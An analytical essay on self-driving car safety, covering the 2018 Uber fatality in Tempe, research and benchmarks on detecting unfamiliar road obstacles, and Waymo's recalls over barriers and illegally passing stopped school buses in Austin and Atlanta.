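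If the hazard remained after that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car was still travelling at 63 km/h (39 mph) when it hit Herzberg.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the existing limits, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. One of those limits restricted how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised it to 20 metres per second cubed, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

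### The causes the NTSB named

The triggering event was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. This exposed weaknesses in the system's classification, prediction and braking. However, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and insufficient measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying enough attention to a system that rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

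The driver was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. Investigators who visited the site at night concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Early accounts had suggested that the driver could have done little. Jenkins (2018) reported that, according to the police chief, the driver said the encounter was "like a flash". Dashboard video could give the same impression, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the collision, but the investigators found visibility at the site considerably better than in the video.

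Uber had also removed some safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

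The NTSB's emphasis on supervision makes sense for a test vehicle, since developers expect an experimental system to make mistakes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) argued that the lesson of Tempe was to make sure the safety driver stays engaged. He thought blaming the driver didn't address the problem, because a person supervising alone can be expected to lose attention at times. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel lacks this backup, so after the same prediction error, only the system's own emergency response would be left to prevent a crash.

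### Is a person crossing mid-block an edge case?

Some people in the industry wanted pedestrians to become more predictable. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose fund invests in driverless start-ups, said the message to pedestrians was "Please be lawful and please be considerate". Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) quoted him to argue the opposite.

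The crossing could be considered unusual because signs on the median prohibited it, Arizona law required pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way, and the ten-year crash record for that stretch contained no pedestrian deaths or injuries. But Arizona law also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road. Whether Herzberg had the right of way affects who was at fault, but a car has to respond to a person in front of it in either case.

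The evidence that such crossings were foreseeable is much stronger. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. A brick pattern in the median looked like a footpath. Discover's *Video Shows Self-Driving Uber Inaction in Pedestrian Death* cited a local newspaper's report that people often crossed there. In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark.

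In his 2018 talk, Koopman described edge cases as things developers didn't think of, and said that a pedestrian in the road is expected. By that standard, a mid-block crossing is not an edge case. A person pushing a bicycle could be an edge case under his later definition, which is based on gaps in the training data, but the NTSB did not report what Uber's training data contained.

Uber knew that its cars might encounter jaywalkers, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to anticipate them. But it didn't specify that its software should anticipate them too. The company may not have foreseen, however, that the software would repeatedly change its classification of the pedestrian.

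### What Uber changed, and whether it would have helped

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The revised system kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked even when braking could only make an impact less severe. After moving its own radars to another frequency, Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

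To test the software changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. The company told the NTSB that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the collision. But the new version also included other changes, and because it classified her correctly, the test doesn't show how well the system would have performed if her classification had kept changing.

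A system that kept Herzberg's tracking history would have had time to react. Within Uber's old braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. By then, the lidar had been detecting her for about 3 seconds, and she had moved about 5 metres sideways in that time.

But keeping the history might not have been enough. In the NTSB's timeline, the system classified her as a bicycle throughout the period from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It had up to a second of usable history in that interval, yet kept predicting that she would follow the lane. A better design would also have to let observed sideways movement outweigh the goal assumed for an object's class.

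Uber reported that ending braking suppression had not led to more false alarms. At that point, it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speeds it had used in Tempe.

### Objects of uncertain class in later systems

Some later software keeps an object's track when its class changes. Autoware, an open-source driving system, runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model simultaneously to allow for changes between the two, according to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*. TIER IV's *autoware multi object tracker* lists this combined tracker as the default for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. It suits a person pushing a bicycle when the assigned class switches between pedestrian and bicycle. Herzberg's class switched between vehicle, other and bicycle, so this pairing alone would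 not have preserved her track.

Other designs predict an object's movement without assigning it a specific class. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a test in which a box fell out of the back of a truck. The perception software couldn't place the box in an existing category, so it labelled the box a generic object and sent its current and estimated future positions to the planner, which stopped the vehicle. Uber's 2018 system would have predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was.

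Aurora also uses a lidar that measures velocity directly, which Aurora's *Continuous Real-Time Sensor Recalibration* describes. This gives the system some information about an object's movement before it has a tracking history. But such a lidar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, and Herzberg was walking almost at right angles to the beam. When the radar first detected her, her walking contributed only about 0.14 metres per second along the beam. To measure how fast she was crossing, the system would still have needed to compare her successive positions.

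## Objects that no training label covers

Uber's 2018 system had a class for objects it could not identify, although it handled that class badly. Many perception models have no such class, so they label an armchair that has fallen off a truck as something else. Researchers therefore test whether a model can detect that an object is unlike anything in its training data, even if it cannot identify the object.

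Such objects also endanger human drivers. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

### Why a model gives a known label to an unknown object

Much of this research uses semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar scan. For each pixel, the model computes a raw score z for each of its K classes. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

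p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

A segmentation network gives each pixel the class with the highest probability, even if none of the classes fits. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects, can also draw no box. But that treats the object as background, which is also wrong if the object is lying in the road.

In *SDAC*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without a bus class labelled an overturned white bus as buildings in the background. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by Li, Xiang and colleagues, a lidar model labelled an armchair on the road as "road". Another lidar model, tested by Nekrasov and colleagues, labelled a chair as "other-vehicle" with high confidence. Labelling the armchair as road is more dangerous than labelling the chair as a vehicle, because a self-driving car will brake for a vehicle in its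 lane but will drive over road.

Developers can add an "unknown" class and train it on the objects their other classes leave out. Li and colleagues found that in lidar recordings these objects are mostly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so the model learns to recognise those rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

### How to compute a novelty score

Instead of adding a class, researchers can compute a number that should be high when the input is unfamiliar. The simplest novelty score uses the softmax probabilities. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compute it for each pixel as

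S = 1 − max p_k

so a pixel whose best class has a probability of 0.6 scores 0.4. The weakness of this score is the over-confidence on unfamiliar inputs that Koopman noted.

An energy score uses the raw scores before softmax:

E = −log [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a model with three classes gives one pixel the raw scores 10, 6 and 5, and another pixel 5, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the highest probability is 0.976 and S is 0.024 for both pixels. The energy is −10.02 for the first pixel and −5.02 for the second. The second pixel is more novel as measured by energy, because its raw scores are only weak evidence for any class.

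A different approach is to measure distance in feature space. Before it assigns classes, a neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images tend to have similar features. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, average the features over a whole image and compare the result f with the stored features of all training images:

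D = ‖f − f₅₀‖²

Here f₅₀ is the 50th closest training image. Using the 50th instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making a new image look familiar. An older variant, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the new image's features are from the average of each known class, relative to how much that class varies.

None of these scores measures danger. A harmless plastic bag blowing across the road may get a high score, while a rubbish bin in the middle of the lane may get a low one because the training images contain many rubbish bins on pavements.

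### Detection rates and false alarms

Engineers choose a threshold above which a score triggers a warning. A lower threshold catches more unknown objects but also raises more false alarms. The usual safety measure, FPR95, is the percentage of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

The other common measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all detection rates. A detector that guesses at random has an AP about equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the test images, which can be tiny.

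A small false-positive rate can be misleading because normal pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels. In one widely used set of road images, the ratio is about 326 to 1. A detector with an FPR95 of 5%, meaning a 5% false-positive rate when it catches 95% of obstacle pixels, would flag about 17 normal pixels for each obstacle pixel it caught. At 0.07%, which the best current methods achieve, it would flag about one normal pixel for every four obstacle pixels it caught.

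A moving car also checks many images. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of them, the car gets 1,800 false alarms an hour, which is far too many if it brakes at each one.

Tracking can filter out most of these false alarms if the errors in successive frames are independent, but they usually are not. A manhole cover that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next. With independent errors, a system that reacts only to an object that appears in three consecutive frames would cut the rate to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 4.5 false alarms an hour. Waiting for the two extra frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

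Measures that count pixels can also hide missed objects. If the test images contain one object of 10,000 pixels and five of 100 pixels each, a detector that finds only the large one still detects 95.2% of the anomalous pixels. Some tests therefore also count whole objects, usually with an F1 score, which is 100% if the detector finds every object and raises no false alarms.

### The main test sets, 2016 to 2021

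Lost and Found, published in 2016, was one of the first public test sets for unexpected objects on the road. It shows small obstacles placed on German streets and filmed from a car. Researchers usually use it to test models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street images with 19 evaluation classes. This caused a problem because Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in Cityscapes.

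Fishyscapes followed in 2019. One part is a relabelled selection from Lost and Found, and the other consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from other photographs. Pasting takes little work and allows many kinds of object, but a model may detect the edges or lighting of the pasted patch instead of the unfamiliarity of the object.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs and keeps the correct answers secret so that nobody can tune a method to them. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with 26 types of object that can be anywhere in the scene, such as animals and unusual vehicles. Its obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. There, a method has to find anything on the road surface that a car shouldn't drive over, whether or not its class is known.

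Softmax and Mahalanobis scores, developed for classifying whole images, performed poorly on both tracks. The best method in 2021 was also trained on images of unrelated objects, so that it learned to give uncertain predictions for them. Its AP was above 85% on both tracks, but its F1 score was only 54% when Chan and colleagues counted whole objects on the obstacle track.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

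Scores have since risen considerably. The table shows percentage results on the two tracks. PixOOD, a 2026 method, looks for unfamiliar features, and *OoDDINO* (2025) combines novelty scores with a large pretrained object detector.

| Method | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, tested 2021 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, tested 2021 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
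| Training on unrelated objects, 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| *OoDDINO*, 2025 | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| PixOOD, 2026 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2026 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |
| Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) | 14.6 | 69.7 | 51.3 | 3.8 |

A method that does well on one test set can do poorly on another. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, PixOOD has an AP of 93.6% and an FPR95 of 0.5%, compared with 77.8% and 11.6% for the method of Mu and colleagues. On the anomaly track, the method of Mu and colleagues does better than PixOOD.

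Mu and colleagues argue that most methods learn to detect unusual textures and so overlook familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. They moved objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road, removed implausible results by hand, and trained their model on the more than 6,000 images that remained. The model learned to use the layout of the scene but became worse at detecting very small isolated obstacles, which they consider a trade-off.

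In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese and colleagues used a more general method that needs no examples of strange objects. It relies on SAM 2, a large pretrained model that outlines whatever region a user points to. Their program marks three points near the bottom of the image as road and two near the top as not road, and draws a box around the lower 70%. SAM 2 then estimates how likely each pixel is to be road, and the program treats pixels within the road area that are unlikely to be road as a possible obstacle.

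This also flags lane markings, manhole covers and the car's own bonnet. The program therefore discards patches of fewer than 200 pixels and large patches at the bottom edge. For each remaining patch, a second pretrained model estimates depth from the single image. If the patch has the same depth as the ring of road around it, the program discards it as flat.

The method scored 14.6% on the anomaly track, about what random guessing would score, since roughly 14% of the pixels there are anomalous. Varghese and colleagues explain that many of those anomalies are off the road, which their method doesn't cover. On the obstacle track it scored 51.3%, against 0.3% for a random detector and 30.7% for the best of the seven methods they compared it with. Road inpainting, which Chan and colleagues tested in 2021, scored slightly higher, at 52.6%. It also needs no examples of strange objects, because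 it reconstructs the road as it would look without obstacles and flags the differences.

Varghese and colleagues also tested their method on video, where the results depended heavily on the measure used. On 20 filmed sequences of staged obstacles, AP was 93.3%, but the F1 score for whole objects was only 33.7%. The standard tracking score was slightly below zero, which means that missed objects, false objects and mix-ups between objects together outnumbered the correct detections the program should have made.

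### Corner cases defined by the training data

Earlier classifications of corner cases relied on examples that people find difficult or strange. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one of them counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated driving systems of BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams. They propose a definition based on the data instead. An input x with the correct label y is a corner case if its probability under the distribution of the training data is close to zero:

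P(x, y) ≈ 0

In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks normal but contains something that belongs to no known class, such as a bear on an ordinary street. In a co-variate corner case, all the objects belong to known classes but the whole image looks different, for example because of fog or a different camera.

This definition is close to Koopman's definition of an edge case. Under either one, a situation no longer qualifies once developers add enough suitable recordings to the training data. It also excludes some dangerous situations. For example, a child who might run out from behind a parked car is not a corner case if the training data contain such scenes.

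The formula is hard to apply because almost any high-resolution image has a probability close to zero, so in practice the result depends on how one estimates the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues used the feature distance described above and a related method, with a model trained on Cityscapes. They measured how many ordinary Cityscapes images and how many changed images each method would flag. With feature distance, the false-positive rate at 95% detection was 0.2% for a set of images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, 0.9% for images from India, and 62% for Cityscapes images with artificial fog.

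The artificial fog leaves the camera and the streets unchanged, so the method may have recognised the other sets partly by their cameras and locations. But the detector worked best in the densest fog, which also did the most harm. At the lowest of three fog levels, its false-positive rate was 84%, and one segmentation model still scored 75.8% on its normal task. In the densest fog, the false-positive rate fell to 7% and the model's score fell to 68.5%.

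Schmidt and colleagues also added fog to Lost and Found to test unknown objects and unfamiliar weather together. One model's false-positive rate for unknown objects rose from 26% in clear weather to 45% in the lightest fog, while another's stayed between 15% and 18% at every fog level. Fog therefore doesn't necessarily make unknown objects harder to find, but developers cannot assume that a model tested in clear weather will perform as well in fog.

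### Describing unknown objects in words

Flagging an object as "unknown" may not be enough to determine how a vehicle should respond to it. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) argues that animals, debris and uncommon vehicles call for different responses. A driver would expect a deer to move, for example, but not a mattress.

Open-vocabulary models can label types of objects that nobody marked with boxes in the training images. They build on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from very large collections of captioned images. An open-vocabulary model converts a word and an image region into comparable features and measures how similar they are. Engineers can add "armchair" to the model's vocabulary by typing the word.

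Researchers also use these models to compute novelty scores. A region that matches no description of an ordinary road scene may be an anomaly. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses CLIP in this way to reduce false alarms. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines CLIP with an outline of the road and, without further training, reaches an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

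But the model still compares each region with a list of words that someone has to write. Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) found in *SearchAD* that rare objects cause difficulty even when their names are on the list. They combined 423,798 frames from 11 existing driving datasets and hired an annotation company to search every frame by hand for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, police officers, shopping trolleys and animal statues. The work took eight months and produced more than 513,000 bounding boxes. Even so, 30 of the classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50.

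Embacher and colleagues then gave models a description of each class and had them rank the test images by how well each image matched. The best model without extra training had a mean average precision of 14.3%. For a class that appeared in 100 test images, the model's first 100 results would include about 18 of them on average. GroundingDINO, a well-known open-vocabulary detector, scored 5.3% overall. It scored 11.9% on animals but only 0.6% on rare types of people, such as firefighters and people on crutches. Further training on SearchAD raised another model's score from 9.1% to 12.1%.

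The models often confused the target with something related or similar. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for open bonnets returned cars with an open boot, and the best model mistook a dirty windscreen for fog. Many of the objects were also small. In the class group that includes balls, hydrants and office chairs, the median bounding box was smaller than 28 by 28 pixels.

These scores don't measure how often a car would miss such an object. A detector could label every firefighter a "pedestrian" and still fail to find firefighters in a search. The scores matter more for filling gaps in training data, because a company with millions of recorded frames must find the few that show a rare object before it can train on them. If the search misses most of those frames, people have to do much of that work.

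### What benchmark scores say about road safety

Chan and colleagues warned that their benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for the road, and noted that their datasets were nowhere near large enough to represent every type of anomaly. Their obstacle track has 31 types of object, and a method that finds all of them may still miss other types.

People also chose most of these objects and put them on the road. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with anomalies and staged 68 of them, on quiet streets and at no more than 50 km/h. Staging is sensible because such events are rare, but a surfboard lying on a clear road is easier to see than one sliding between moving cars. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises older test sets for their narrow range of settings and adds more varied weather and traffic.

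Most tests use single images from one camera. A car sees an object repeatedly as it approaches, often with several sensors, so it may do better than a still-image score suggests. It may also do worse if it detects the object too late to stop. Pixel scores don't account for distance, speed or braking. According to *Anomaly Instance Segmentation*, another benchmark's page, they also give too little information for planning or tracking when a scene contains several anomalies.

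Judging safety would require knowing how far away an object is when the system first detects it reliably, and what the car then does. Missing an object in the next lane may have no consequences, but a false alarm on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

Engineers can object that much of this research solves the wrong problem, because a car can avoid an armchair without knowing what it is. Lidar registers the armchair as something that sticks up from the road, just as it would a person in a fox suit. Aurora's truck, for instance, stopped for a fallen box that its software had labelled only as a generic object.

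Nekrasov and colleagues put a chair on the road, and their benchmark counts labeling it "other-vehicle" as a failure. A car would probably have avoided the chair anyway, so the low scores on the benchmark do not measure how often a car would collide. The researchers adapted five standard methods to lidar, and the best reached an average precision of only 5.2%, partly because a scan contains about 100,000 points and only a few dozen belong to an anomaly.

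In 2026, Li and colleagues raised the AP on this test to 61.3% and lowered the FPR95 to 3.3% by training on artificial bumps, which they made by lifting patches of road surface in recorded scans. Their method correctly outlined only 26% of whole objects, no more than one of the simple methods had, but it raised fewer false alarms. Judging by the published scores, it produced about 1.5 false objects for each one it outlined correctly, compared with about 90 for the simple method. An object counts only if the predicted and true outlines overlap by at least half, so some of the remaining 74% may have triggered a partial warning, which could be enough for a car to brake.

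The armchair labelled as "road" shows where the argument from lidar can fail. The sensor measured the armchair, but the software assigned its points to a drivable surface. A separate obstacle check that ignores classes could prevent this by removing the ground from the scan and treating everything left over as an obstacle. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, such methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. A height limit that is too low turns bumps in the road into obstacles, while one that is too high removes a brick along with the ground.

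Lidar can also miss thin objects because it samples the scene along separate beams. The simulated lidar of Gong and colleagues has 64 beams covering 28.8 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 40 cm apart at 50 metres and 16 cm apart at 20 metres. A chain hanging almost level across a driveway could lie between two beams until the car is close. Many robotaxi lidars have more closely spaced beams, which makes the gaps smaller but does not remove them.

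When the system can't classify an obstacle, the planner also has little basis for predicting whether it will move, as in Tempe, or for deciding whether braking hard is worth the risk of being hit from behind. Shape alone also cannot show that a strip of emergency tape closes a street. General obstacle detection works well for solid objects of reasonable size, but poorly for things that are thin, flat or important mainly for what they mean.

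### Waymo's recall over chains and gates

Robotaxis in service have also hit chains and gates, although the cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. On 12 May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 of its fifth-generation automated driving systems. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries.

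The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven of these collisions. Waymo told the agency about the other nine. The company wrote that it had already identified the problem through its internal safety processes and was working on software updates when the investigation began.

The triggering event was a barrier across the car's path, but the weakness in the driving system is less clear. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS stands for automated driving system). This leaves open whether the cars failed to detect the barriers, detected them too late, or detected them in time but planned badly. The company entered "not reported" in the form's field for the cause. It also didn't disclose whether its training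 data included labelled chains and gates, so the barriers may have belonged to a class the system was trained on.

Waymo released new software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every affected car by 26 December. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) confirms that the repair was complete before the recall was announced, so the recall required no further repairs. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no collision rate from before or after it. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, after the release but before the whole fleet had the update, and Waymo did not specify which version that car was running. Judging whether the fix worked would require knowing how often the updated cars encountered such barriers and how many they hit.

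## Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, 2025 and 2026

Waymo disclosed much more about the cause of its December 2025 recall, which concerned stopped school buses. When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop until the signals end, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. State laws differ on whether the rule also covers four-lane roads and roads with a median, according to Education Week (2026).

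From 2025 onwards, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, although this situation is easy to foresee. The buses are large and yellow, and they run to a timetable every school day. Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that school districts publish their stops with estimated times and that Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

### Why a car that had stopped drove off again

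Waymo described the mechanism in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its system has a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the car could calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

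The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that it was impeding a priority vehicle when it should have waited.

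The triggering event was therefore a stopped bus with active signals, together with a car waiting where the software calculated that it was in the way. By Waymo's account, the car was already yielding to the bus, so the weaknesses were in prediction and planning rather than perception. The planning weakness was that the rule about clearing the way could override the rule about waiting. The two rules should never have competed, because, as Koopman points out, a school bus doesn't move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals. The ranking of the rules looks like an insufficiency of specification that was harmless until the predictions changed, which ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency.

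As a remedy, Waymo changed the ranking so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The company did not say whether it also corrected the predictions. If it didn't, the same prediction errors could still cause problems in situations where no such rule applies.

### From the first event to the recall

The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 8 km/h (5 mph) for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through its own fleet monitoring.

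On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes this incident, which the agency learned of from a media report. The two descriptions may refer to the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

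In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and identified the mechanism. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, a software change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no related collisions.

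On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 driving systems. All of them already had the new software, so no further repairs were needed, as with the recall over chains and gates.

### What the cameras in Austin recorded

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. It began looking for Waymo's cars in the footage only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations by the cars. The district found 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

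In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD described one car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Four days later Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

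Koopman thinks Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. Waymo could have avoided known stops at pick-up times, or treated every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, regardless of its lights. The second option would sometimes leave a robotaxi waiting behind an empty parked bus.

The district pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because installation took until 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence. By then the whole fleet had the update, and the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it, according to a district statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating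 Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Such recordings can help a system recognise that a bus's signals are on, but they are less useful for resolving the conflict between two driving rules, which depended on predictions about traffic.

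According to the commentary *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* in the same magazine, Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later. More violations followed the session. On 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to a waiting bus.

The district's total reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Harris (2026) put it at 25 in a commentary published in April. The table compares these counts with the numbers expected at the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week. The numbers of school weeks are estimates that allow for holidays.

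| Period | School weeks | Violations recorded | Expected at the autumn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 12.5 | 19 | 19 |
| 17 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Mid-January to early April 2026 | 11 | 1 | 16 or 17 |

The small drop after the November hotfix could be chance. At an unchanged rate, a count of five or lower would occur roughly one time in four. The drop after mid-January is far too large to be chance. Some change after the hotfix, either in the software or in where and when the cars drove, probably caused this larger drop in Austin.

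### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January 2026

One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight, and the street has two through lanes in each direction and no median.

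1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
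6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were driving five of them. Nobody was hurt.

The system correctly stopped and asked for help in time, but the car moved off after a wrong answer. This incident doesn't fit the mechanism in the recall report, in which a car moves off to clear the way for the bus.

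The question shows that the system had detected a possible school bus, but not whether the system was uncertain about the lights or whether Waymo's cars routinely request confirmation at school buses. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The video may have been unclear or delayed, or the assistant may have misread the question. Four vehicles had just driven past the bus, which could also have suggested that its signals were off.

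Each of these causes would call for a different repair, such as better video or a clearer question. In every case, though, it would help if the car stayed where it was for as long as its own sensors detected flashing red lights or a stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. A wrong "no" can send a car into the path of a child, which is worse than the short wait caused by a wrong "yes". This safeguard would fail if the car's perception missed the signals too.

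A month before the incident, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played at stopped school buses and under what criteria the system or an assistant could let a car proceed.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but neither Peña's statement nor the recall report includes a rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars. Peña also said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure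 covers driving in general and doesn't show how the cars behave at school buses.

Human drivers set a low standard for stopping for school buses. A survey-based estimate cited by Education Week puts illegal passes in the United States at 42 million a year. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 a year, so Waymo accounts for well under 1% of the city's recorded passes.

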